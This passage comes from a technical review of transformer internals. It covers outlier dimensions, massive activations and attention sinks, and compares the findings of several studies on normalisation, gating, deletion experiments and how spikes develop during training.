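The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the vector to, for example, 16 numbers, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands these to one number per coordinate. Swish is a smooth nonlinear function, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns each result into a multiplier between 0 and 1. The network can now shrink any coordinate without relying on a large value in another coordinate. Its gains also became more even, with the gain furthest from 1 at 0.73, compared with 0.004 in the baseline.

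Both additions reduced the largest values and slightly lowered the loss compared with gated attention alone. GatedNorm can adjust each coordinate separately, while an outlier can only scale all the others together, so the lower loss doesn't show that outliers were hurting performance. When Qiu and colleagues instead used a single multiplier for the whole vector, outliers shrank by a similar amount but performance stayed close to the baseline. This is the best support for the hypothesis, because one multiplier per token provides the kind of rescaling they attribute to outliers.

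Moving outliers and replacing them also have different effects when the numbers are stored at 4-bit precision. On 11 benchmarks, the 24.6-billion-parameter model averaged 52.7% with gated attention alone, 53.0% with PreAffine and 54.8% with GatedNorm. At 4-bit precision, with a standard method for smoothing outliers, these averages fell to 51.2%, 50.2% and 53.6%. PreAffine lost the most, as expected if large values still occur inside its normalisation step.

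### Is outlier-driven rescaling essential?

It is too strong to call outlier-driven rescaling "essential for transformer training", as the title of Qiu and colleagues' paper does. In their optimiser experiments, Kaul and colleagues trained models with almost no outliers and similar perplexity. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a method that gradually replaces normalisation inside the model with fixed scalings, and reports modest increases in loss on a collection of simple stories. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, loss rose by 0.259 when they replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which treats each coordinate separately, but *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) notes that Dynamic Tanh has matched RMSNorm at 34 billion parameters and above.

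Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that models need large coordinates. To test whether these coordinates arise because a single residual stream has to serve as both working memory and the source of the final prediction, Vemula trained models with a working stream that layers could overwrite and a separate answer stream that they could only add to. By the end of training, the models made their predictions from the answer stream alone.

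The answer stream still had a large coordinate. In the models with 290 million parameters, its largest coordinate had an average magnitude 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. The standard model's outlier was about as large on other tokens as on the first, so it was an outlier dimension and not a massive activation, despite the paper's title.

Vemula takes this as evidence that the outlier has a function. But the outlier may have carried over from the working stream, since the answer stream receives its content from there through a map that starts as an exact copy, and the largest value was on coordinate 22 in both streams. Normalising the queries and keys also reduced the ratio, to 6.8, with similar perplexity.

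### Outlier dimensions and common words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* that some outlier dimensions carry content. They studied the last layer of eight models, just before the unembedding matrix turns a token's vector into a score (logit) for every possible next token. They ranked the layer's values by magnitude over 50,000 Wikipedia passages and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1%.

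They then set these coordinates to zero, or set everything else to zero, and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
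| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Deleting as many random coordinates as there are outlier dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. With only its 36 outlier dimensions, Pythia-12b predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for another 5,015. Without them, it predicted 11,116 distinct tokens, compared with 7,504 for the full model. The outlier dimensions therefore push the model towards common words.

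A token's logit is a sum over coordinates, so Macocco and colleagues could split it exactly:

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i u_{ti} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i u_{ti}.$$

Here $c$ is the last-layer vector, $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$, and $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions. In Pythia-12b, the outlier dimensions added about 5 to the logit of "the", which multiplies its odds by about 148 relative to a word that gets no such bonus. The bonus was about the same in passages where the model predicted "States", correctly or not, but there the other coordinates favoured "States" by enough to outweigh it. The outlier dimensions thus work like a fixed preference for common words, which the other coordinates must outweigh for the model to predict a less common one.

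This account fits five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions to the logits nearly cancelled out, and deleting the outliers had little effect. Deleting them from Stable-12B greatly reduced its accuracy, but they favoured no particular words. Models can also favour common words without outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12b had only one outlier dimension, which had no effect on accuracy, but the model already predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often.

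In *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied BERT and RoBERTa. They found that the size of the outliers in hidden layers correlated with the training-data frequency of the word being read, not that of the word being predicted. Some outliers affected performance most in the middle layers, where this correlation was strongest, while others mattered more towards the end. According to Macocco and colleagues, BERT tended to predict more common words after the outliers were deleted, the opposite of their own result. An outlier's link to word frequency therefore doesn't determine what the model uses it for.

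### Outlier dimensions after fine-tuning

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, asked whether a single outlier dimension was enough to perform a task. They fine-tuned eight models on five GLUE tasks with two possible answers each. For each model, they took the coordinate with the highest variance, chose a threshold using 500 training sentences, and assigned each sentence an answer based on whether its value on that coordinate was above the threshold.

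In GPT-2, this rule averaged 79.7% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 81.9% for the full model. In BERT, the figures were 69.4% and 83.6%. Results also varied by task within the same model. Pythia-410M's accuracy did not drop on one task, but on another it fell from 71.9% to 47.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common answers.

The GPT-2 result shows that an outlier dimension can hold task content, but not that the content was there before fine-tuning. Training on a two-way task rewards separating the two answers as widely as possible, which is easy to do along a coordinate that already varies a lot. The result also doesn't show that the model needs this coordinate. Rudman and colleagues found other single coordinates that could be used to answer the same questions. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier dimension came within 0.6% of the full model on a task where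 the largest fell short by 22.7%.

### Different outliers in different layers

The studies use the same name for coordinates that meet quite different criteria.

| Study | Location | What counts as an outlier | Normalisation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Most layers of BERT-family models | Extreme LayerNorm gain and bias | Large |
| Qiu and colleagues | Throughout Pre-Norm models | Large values for most tokens | Very small |
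| Macocco and colleagues | Last layer | Median value in the top 1% | Large in some models |
| Rudman and colleagues | Sentence vectors after fine-tuning | Variance at least five times the average | Not reported |

Rudman and colleagues select coordinates whose values vary between sentences. This excludes coordinates with a constant large value, which could still dominate the normalisation factor. Macocco and colleagues report that most of their last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so the rescaling and word-frequency accounts mostly apply to different coordinates.

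The gains support this division. Inside Pre-Norm models, a tiny gain stops the outlier from contributing much directly. But in Pythia-12b's final LayerNorm, 16 of the 52 most extreme gains belong to the 36 outlier dimensions, and Macocco and colleagues conclude that the gains help to enlarge them. This makes sense if these dimensions serve to influence the prediction, because no other normalisation step follows.

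BERT's large gains don't rule out the rescaling hypothesis, because BERT normalises at the end of each layer. The gain there multiplies the vector that the next layer receives, so a large gain works much like a PreAffine multiplier: it creates a large coordinate that enters the next normalisation factor. BERT's outliers could therefore rescale other coordinates, carry content, or do both, and the deletion experiments don't separate these possibilities.

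### What a deletion measures

The effect of a deletion depends on whether it comes before or after normalisation. Suppose a head reads the vector $x$ along a direction $w$, with the gains already merged into $w$. Its reading is $\sqrt{d}\,(w^\top x)/|x|$. If you set the outlier coordinate $x_o$ to zero before RMSNorm, the reading becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,(w^\top x - w_o x_o)}{|x|\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

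The subtraction removes the outlier's direct contribution. Dividing by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ then multiplies what remains by 1.15 when $r$ is 0.5, by 2.3 when $r$ is 0.9, and by 7.1 when $r$ is 0.99.

Attention scores change more because queries and keys both grow. If $r$ is 0.9 for every token, all the scores become about 5.3 times as large. If a head is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring token's share of the attention would rise from 73% to more than 99%. The head's output could therefore change drastically even if the head used no information from the outlier.

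In their equations, Macocco and colleagues multiply the last-layer values directly by the unembedding matrix, which implies that they deleted dimensions after the final normalisation. Deleting dimensions at that point doesn't change the scale of the others, so the drop in accuracy is good evidence that the deleted dimensions contribute directly to the predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues changed vectors that later layers normalised again, so their results combine the effects of lost content and changes in scale.

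An analyst can separate the two effects by setting the coordinate to zero while keeping each token's original normalisation factor, so that any remaining change comes from lost content. To measure the effect of scale, the analyst can keep the coordinate in the reading but compute the factor without it.

Replacing the coordinate with its average tests only the effect of its variation between tokens. If the coordinate gives "the" a fixed bonus, that bonus would remain almost unchanged, so a small effect would not mean that the coordinate has no influence on predictions.

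## How does a massive activation turn a token into an attention sink?

A massive activation doesn't attract attention simply by being large, because Pre-Norm gives every token's vector roughly the same length before a head computes its key. It attracts attention by changing the vector's direction. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues trace this process from an early feed-forward block to the attention scores of later heads. (Their first author, Shangwen Sun, is not the Mingjie Sun who led the 2024 study that named massive activations.)

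### Where the spike begins and ends

Spike tokens (those that develop massive activations) have ordinary values until one or two early blocks, which Sun and colleagues call step-up blocks, add extreme ones. Near the end of the model, step-down blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

| Model | Layers | Feed-forward blocks that add the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
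|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Feed-forward in layer 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | Feed-forward in layer 27, attention in layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Layer 5 | Feed-forward in layers 45 to 47, attention in layer 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Feed-forward in layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Layer 7 | Attention in layer 40 |

The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same coordinates, so the spike stays in the residual stream until the step-down blocks remove it.

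Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations come from one layer, which they call the "Massive Emergence Layer". They place it at layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, which is consistent with the table. But when they removed the feed-forward block from this layer, the first token still developed large values in the middle layers that faded in deeper layers. Other blocks can therefore produce part of a spike, and in Qwen2.5-7B two blocks normally contribute.

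Studies also disagree about Llama models. Shi and colleagues put the emergence layer of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 6, while Mao and colleagues find the spike in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a further-trained Llama model of the same size. This may be because they use different criteria. Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output above 100 and more than ten times the median, while Shi and colleagues look for a jump of several hundred times between layers.

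### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

The feed-forward blocks in these models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear readings of the same input. If $h$ is the token's normalised vector, the block computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B it barely changes the gate values of spike tokens, so they treat it as the identity function for these tokens.

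Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, which belong to hidden unit $i$, and let $D_{ki}$ be the weight from that unit to output coordinate $k$. Then

$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h) = h^\top\Big(\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top\Big)h = h^\top S_k\,h.$$

The matrix $S_k$ is the symmetric part of the matrix in brackets. The antisymmetric part always contributes zero. A symmetric matrix splits into eigenvectors $s_m$ at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, so

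$$h^\top S_k\,h = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m^\top h)^2.$$

At the spike coordinates of a step-up block, unlike at most coordinates, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. The output there is approximately $\lambda(s^\top h)^2$, so the block squares the input's projection onto one direction $s$ and multiplies the result by a large number.

RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$ when its gains are merged into the next matrices. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, then $s^\top h = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ and

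$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

The preprint gives the output here as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, but $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ should be squared, which makes the output $\lambda d\cos^2\theta$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a cosine of 0.5, the correct output is $1{,}024\lambda$, while the printed formula gives $32\lambda$. The square also explains why so few tokens spike. For a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages $\lambda$, while a perfectly aligned token gets 4,096 times as much.

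The direction $s$ comes from a few hidden units that have unusually large output weights and whose rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. If $u_i = c\,g_i$, the unit computes $c\,(g_i^\top h)^2$, the square of a single projection. When such a unit feeds several output coordinates, they all respond to the same direction and rise together.

The ratios between spike coordinates are then nearly the same for every token, because they depend on the eigenvalues. Among the four values that the 2024 study reported for Llama-2-7B, 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547, and 802 is 1.68 times 477. These values fit the pattern if each pair belongs to one token.

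RMSNorm's gains can add to the amplification. Shi and colleagues measured vectors after the gains were applied, so the lengths could differ between tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector became much longer than the others at layer 7 because it was concentrated on coordinates with large gains. Under the quadratic formula, doubling the input's length quadruples the output. Removing this RMSNorm made the spike much smaller but didn't eliminate it.

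### The gating coordinate

Mao and colleagues dispute the assumption that SiLU has little effect. They compared the gate values of first tokens before and after SiLU in six models. If SiLU left the values unchanged, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths | Gating coordinate | Sign that triggers a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
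| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | Positive |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | Positive |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | Positive |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | Negative |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | Negative |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | Negative |

They conclude that the assumption roughly holds only for Llama-2-7B. In their account, a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input, which they call the massive activation gating channel, controls whether a spike forms. In one random sequence of tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, the first token had a value of 8.8 at coordinate 894 and values below 2 in magnitude at every other coordinate. The other tokens' values at coordinate 894 ranged from −0.8 to 1.0.

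Suppose that this coordinate has the value $x$ and the rest of the input stays fixed. As $x$ grows, each unit's gate and up readings become proportional to $x$. SiLU keeps the positive gate readings and removes the negative ones, which gives

$$F(h) \approx x^2 \sum_{i:\,g_{ic}>0} g_{ic}\,u_{ic}\,D_i,$$

where $c$ is the gating coordinate and $D_i$ is the column of $W_{\text{down}}$ that belongs to unit $i$. In Llama-3.2-1B, unit 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the squared size of the coefficients in this sum. Its column already has a few extreme entries, so the output has the same shape whatever the token is.

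Mao and colleagues tested this by giving the block random inputs with a few large values. Moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

The objection to the SiLU assumption is correct for the whole vector of gate values, but the quadratic formula only requires SiLU to leave the gate values of the units that write the spike unchanged. It does so when those values are large and positive. Both accounts therefore attribute the spike to a few units whose output grows with the square of the input. However, a pure square responds equally to $h$ and $-h$, while in the gating account only one sign triggers the spike, because SiLU blocks the relevant units for the other.

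SwiGLU isn't essential either. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar spikes in feed-forward blocks without a gate, and Sun and colleagues also found them with other designs. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), a 393-million-parameter model used a version of SwiGLU that caps each hidden unit's output at 100. The first token peaked at 241, compared with 261 in an otherwise identical model with ordinary SwiGLU. This is weak evidence against the amplifier, because a peak of that size doesn't require hidden values far above 100.

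### Why first tokens and delimiters spike

The amplifier works only if a token's vector points along $s$, the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues tested which tokens do this by placing every item in a model's vocabulary at the first position. Between 98.4% and 99.9% became spike tokens, depending on the model, but they rarely did so at later positions. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. The test covered seven Llama and Qwen models but not Mistral-7B, where Oh and colleagues found the spike on the first full stop.

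The first token is special because it can attend only to itself. Softmax over a single score always gives 1, so the attention block adds

$$\sum_j W_{OV}^{(j)}\,h,$$

where $j$ runs over the heads and $h$ is the normalised vector. This is the same fixed matrix in every text. According to Sun and colleagues, it steers first tokens towards the trigger direction. Their formula applies the matrix to the unnormalised vector, but this changes only the length of the output and not its direction.

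A fixed matrix doesn't fully explain why later tokens behave differently. If every head divided its attention the same way, a later token would receive a weighted average of what each visible token would receive alone. An average of vectors that all point towards $s$ also points towards $s$. The vectors of different words may point in opposite directions along $s$ and cancel out, but this is unlikely if only one sign triggers a spike, as in the gating account. The other possibility is that heads divide their attention differently, so their contributions no longer add up to a vector pointing towards $s$. Sun and colleagues don't work out this step.

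In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the first-position sink to a circuit in two blocks. They conclude that the sink arises from causal attention, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and does not require the first token to have any particular meaning. This agrees with the vocabulary test.

Full stops and line breaks resemble first tokens because they attend mostly to themselves. Their embeddings line up closely with RMSNorm's gains in the early layers, so their normalised vectors are unusually long. This lengthens both the query and the key, which raises the token's attention score with itself. In several heads, the token then receives little information from the rest of the text, and the same matrices can move it towards the trigger direction. This account doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break spikes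 in Llama-2-7B.

Besides isolation, attention to another token can cause a spike. In vision-language models, which process images and text, an image token can develop a spike by attending to a text token that already has one. *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports that blocking this attention suppressed the image token's spike on 75% to 100% of images.

### From a spike to a nearly constant key

After the step-up block, RMSNorm divides the whole vector by a factor that depends almost entirely on the spike. For example, a token in a 4,096-dimensional model might have values of 2,622 and 1,547 at two coordinates and 0.2 everywhere else. Before the learned gains are applied, RMSNorm turns the two large values into about 55 and 32.5 and the others into about 0.004. In a token without a spike, where every value is 0.2, each value would become 1. The spike token's other values are therefore about 240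 times smaller in the input to later heads.

Sun and colleagues describe the result as a sparse, near-constant vector. Since the ratios between the spike coordinates are nearly fixed, two spike tokens have almost the same normalised vector even if they began as different words. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity between spike tokens varied before the step-up block and was close to 1 afterwards. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's direction was nearly the same across tasks, for inputs of about 10 to over 1,000 tokens.

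The key is then almost constant too. If $C$ is the set of spike coordinates, the head computes

$$k = W_K h \approx \sum_{c\in C} h_c\,W_K e_c,$$

where $W_K e_c$ is column $c$ of $W_K$. A key built from two columns lies in a plane, and fixed ratios reduce the plane to nearly a single direction, the sink-key direction. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy one or two dimensions, out of the 128 in a typical head. The value vector comes from the same input, so it also carries little about the original word.

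RMSNorm's gains could weaken this effect. Qiu and colleagues found a gain of 0.004 at a coordinate that was large for every token. If both spike coordinates in the example had this gain and the others had a gain of 1, the spike and the remaining content would be about equally long, so the key could vary with the word. The one- or two-dimensional keys suggest that this doesn't usually happen in the models Sun and colleagues studied.

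### Sink heads and non-sink heads

Every head receives the same near-constant vector from a spike token, but the token does not become a sink in every head. The attention score is $q^\top k$, so it depends on how well the head's queries line up with the direction of the key it computes from that vector. In a sink head, the queries of most tokens are closer to that direction than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so the sink scores higher in almost any text. In other heads, the queries line up better with ordinary keys, and attention depends on the content of the text.

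A sink's score must be well above the other tokens' scores to get most of the attention in a long text. If 1,000 ordinary tokens each have a score of 0, a sink with a score of 5 gets 13% of the attention, while a sink with a score of 10 gets 96%.

The direct evidence for this difference between heads is limited. Sun and colleagues show a two-dimensional t-SNE map of queries and keys for one representative head of each kind. t-SNE mostly preserves which points are neighbours but can distort distances. Attention scores also depend on the lengths of the vectors, so the maps illustrate the explanation but test it only weakly.

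The order in which massive activations and sinks appear across layers fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the largest residual value jumps two layers before attention to the beginning-of-sequence token does in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found strong sinks in the layer after the one where the massive activation emerges. However, the first token attracted some extra attention in the emergence layer, before that layer's feed-forward block had added the massive activation. In this model, the massive activation may strengthen a sink that has already begun to form.

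Mao and colleagues ran a more direct test in Llama-3.2-1B by changing the first token's value at coordinate 894 just before the block that creates the spike. They then measured the next layer's sink score, which is the average share of attention that all tokens give to the first one. The score was 0.89 at the coordinate's normal value of 8.8 and fell to about 0.46 when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, where the massive activations also disappeared.

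The spike therefore causes much of this sink. Part of the remaining 0.46 comes from how the score is calculated, because the first token can attend only to itself and other early tokens have few tokens to choose from. If every token in a ten-token sentence spread its attention evenly, the score would still be 0.29.

Setting the coordinate to zero did not weaken the sink, and the score stayed near 0.89 until the coordinate was lowered to about −2.5. Perhaps the token's other coordinates also drive the amplifier, so the trigger direction isn't exactly the axis of coordinate 894. Or perhaps the spike shrinks but remains large enough to dominate the normalised vector. Mao and colleagues show the massive activations only at the extremes of this test, 25 and −25, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

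### How spikes develop during training

Massive activations are absent when training begins. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracks the ratio of the largest value to the median. In many layers this ratio peaks early and then declines, and a fitted curve accounts for 98.4% of its variation on average. The ratio can mislead because it also rises when the median falls. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that the ratio kept rising in one layer of a 51-million-parameter model while the massive activation itself shrank.

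Which coordinates spike depends on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had no overlap in their three largest coordinates. In the default run, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. This fits the earlier point that Adam can favour single coordinates without favouring any particular one.

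McClendon and colleagues explain the rise and peak as a balance between the optimiser's updates and weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step. Let $w$ be the weights that write to a spike coordinate, $\hat g$ the gradient after Adam's division, and $\delta$ the weight-decay coefficient. The weights grow as long as

$$\frac{-\langle w, \hat g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2} > \delta.$$

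The left-hand side is the rate at which the optimiser enlarges the weights. If this rate is proportional to $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the activation's size, growth stops when $m$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so quadrupling the weight decay halves the peak. Peaks in the 51-million-parameter model followed this rule closely, but McClendon and colleagues chose the exponent to fit those peaks, so the match isn't an independent test.

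An experiment gives stronger evidence that weight decay matters. When training continued without weight decay from a checkpoint near the peak, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11%, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation levelled off in that comparison instead of falling.

Adam's division is also necessary for the balance. The raw gradients that support the large coordinates in Pythia were about 100 times too weak to overcome weight decay, but after the division they were strong enough.

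Attention sinks may themselves encourage massive activations during training, an idea that McClendon and colleagues build on from Chen, Lin and Yao. A token that many others attend to receives gradients from all of them. RMSNorm divides the gradient that passes back through it by the token's normalisation factor. A large spike increases this factor and so protects the token from large updates. When McClendon and colleagues deleted individual large coordinates, the gradient changed roughly in inverse proportion to the factor, as the proposal predicts. A weak sink early in training could therefore encourage a spike, which then strengthens the sink.

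The near-constant vector takes time to develop during training. In Pythia-410m, the three largest coordinates accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. The length of the remaining coordinates therefore fell from about 67% of the total length to 10%, which reduced how much the key could vary with the token's other content.

At step 16,000, deleting one of the three coordinates lowered the share of attention on the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015, while deleting all three lowered it by 0.08. Tests that delete one coordinate at a time can therefore greatly underestimate how much a sink depends on its spike.

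## Can massive activations and attention sinks occur without each other?

In an ordinary Pre-Norm model, a massive activation gives its token a nearly constant key, and many heads then attend heavily to that token, making it a sink. But the two obstruct independent reading of subspaces in different ways. A massive activation increases its token's normalisation factor, which weakens what every head reads from the rest of that token's vector. A sink draws attention away from all the other tokens through softmax. If the two can occur separately, removing one may leave the other in place.

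### Sinks with much smaller activations

Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, changing one design choice at a time. They give the training length as 100 billion tokens, although the settings in their appendix (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to 10 billion. For each model they report the largest magnitude in the residual stream and the sink ratio. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text gets more than 30% of the attention on average.

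| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, QK variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich norm applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, that output has a length of 64 before the learned gains, so without large gains no block can add more than 64 to a coordinate. Reaching a value of 520 would take at least nine blocks, whereas one feed-forward block can add thousands in an ordinary Pre-Norm model. With sandwich norm, the largest value fell by 86%, but the sink ratio hardly changed.

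The QK variant normalises queries and keys instead of the block's input. Its largest activation is 92, below the threshold of 100 in the 2024 definition of a massive activation, yet 42% of heads have a sink. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations arise mainly to influence queries and keys. Training may instead have kept the coordinates small because value vectors in this design come from the unnormalised stream, so a coordinate in the thousands would produce enormous messages unless $W_V$ filtered it out.

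Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced, has no normalisation factor at all. It applies the same S-shaped function to each coordinate:

$$\text{DyT}(x)_j = \gamma_j \tanh(\alpha x_j) + \beta_j.$$

Tanh never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a huge coordinate cannot shrink the others. The model still used its first token as a sink, in more heads than with Pre-Norm. Sun and colleagues attribute this to "alternative strategies" that they don't identify.

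Removing the normalisation factor stops subspaces that use different coordinates from affecting each other at this step, but subspaces that share coordinates still do, so they cannot always be read independently. For example, suppose that $\alpha$ and $\gamma_j$ in the formula are 1, $\beta_j$ is 0, and a signal adds 1 to a coordinate. The signal changes the output by 0.76 if the coordinate would otherwise be 0, but by only 0.03 if other content has already put 2 there.

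Two other results support the separation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Dynamic Tanh reduced the largest activations in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model, while attention stayed concentrated, although less strongly. This weakening differs from the increase that Sun and colleagues found, but it was observed in attention patterns on short example texts, not measured with a sink ratio. McClendon and colleagues cite V-scale, a training method that weakens the gradients passing back through value vectors. It suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

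### Large activations with few sinks

The opposite case comes from an experiment on context length. Normally, a model learns to predict every token, including those near the beginning with few tokens before them. Sun and colleagues trained some models with the first 1,024 or 2,048 positions left out of the training loss.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
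|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The largest value rose about tenfold in three of these models, while the share of heads with a sink fell to 13% or less. Sun and colleagues argue that sinks help a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter, and that this is less useful in a model trained only on late positions.

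Both measures leave room for doubt. The appendix defines the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens. The models in the last four rows never had to predict anything that early in a text, so their heads might use sinks at later positions, which the ratio doesn't cover. A largest value of 38,470 could come from a massive activation on one token or from an outlier dimension, and the table doesn't show which.

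Smaller changes to training also moved the two measures in opposite directions. Without weight decay, the largest value tripled to 12,275 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Doubling the training tokens halved the largest value to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%. Once a massive activation dominates its token's vector, making it larger barely changes the normalised vector, so the activation's size is a poor guide to the sink's strength.

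Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, also varied which tokens the models had to predict, using models with about a million parameters. The first token received 31.6% of the attention on average when the models had to predict every token, but 4.9% when they had to predict only the answer to a final question. This supports the idea that sinks develop because heads must produce an output even where they have nothing useful to read. But here the largest activations also fell, from 75 to 26, so the experiment doesn't separate attention sinks from massive activations.

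### The size of a head

A head can use a sink-key direction only if it can separate that direction from the keys of ordinary tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore expected heads with fewer dimensions to have fewer sinks. With 32 heads per layer, increasing the head dimension from 8 to 128 raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0% and the largest value from 291 to 3,818.

That change also makes the whole attention block larger, so they ran a second test that kept the number of heads times the head dimension constant. The sink ratio was 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions per layer, 46.0% with 32 heads of 128, and 52.1% with 16 heads of 256. Head dimension therefore affects the sink ratio even when total capacity is fixed.

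However, this ratio is a share of each model's heads, and the models have very different numbers of heads. Across 32 layers, 11.0% of the small heads is about 1,800 heads, while 46.0% of the standard heads is about 470. The model with small heads therefore has more sink heads in total, although a smaller share of its heads have sinks.

### Gates in place of sinks

A token with a high attention weight and a small value vector reduces a head's output, because it takes up attention and contributes little. A gate can reduce the output directly. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tests a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the receiving token. Models with this gate had no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

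Sun and colleagues tested which properties of the gate matter. Some gates depended on the token's current vector, others on its position alone or its original embedding, and others were fixed after training.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Depends on current vector, separate for each coordinate of the output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
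| Depends on current vector, separate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Depends on current vector, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Depends on position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends on token embedding only | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Fixed, separate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

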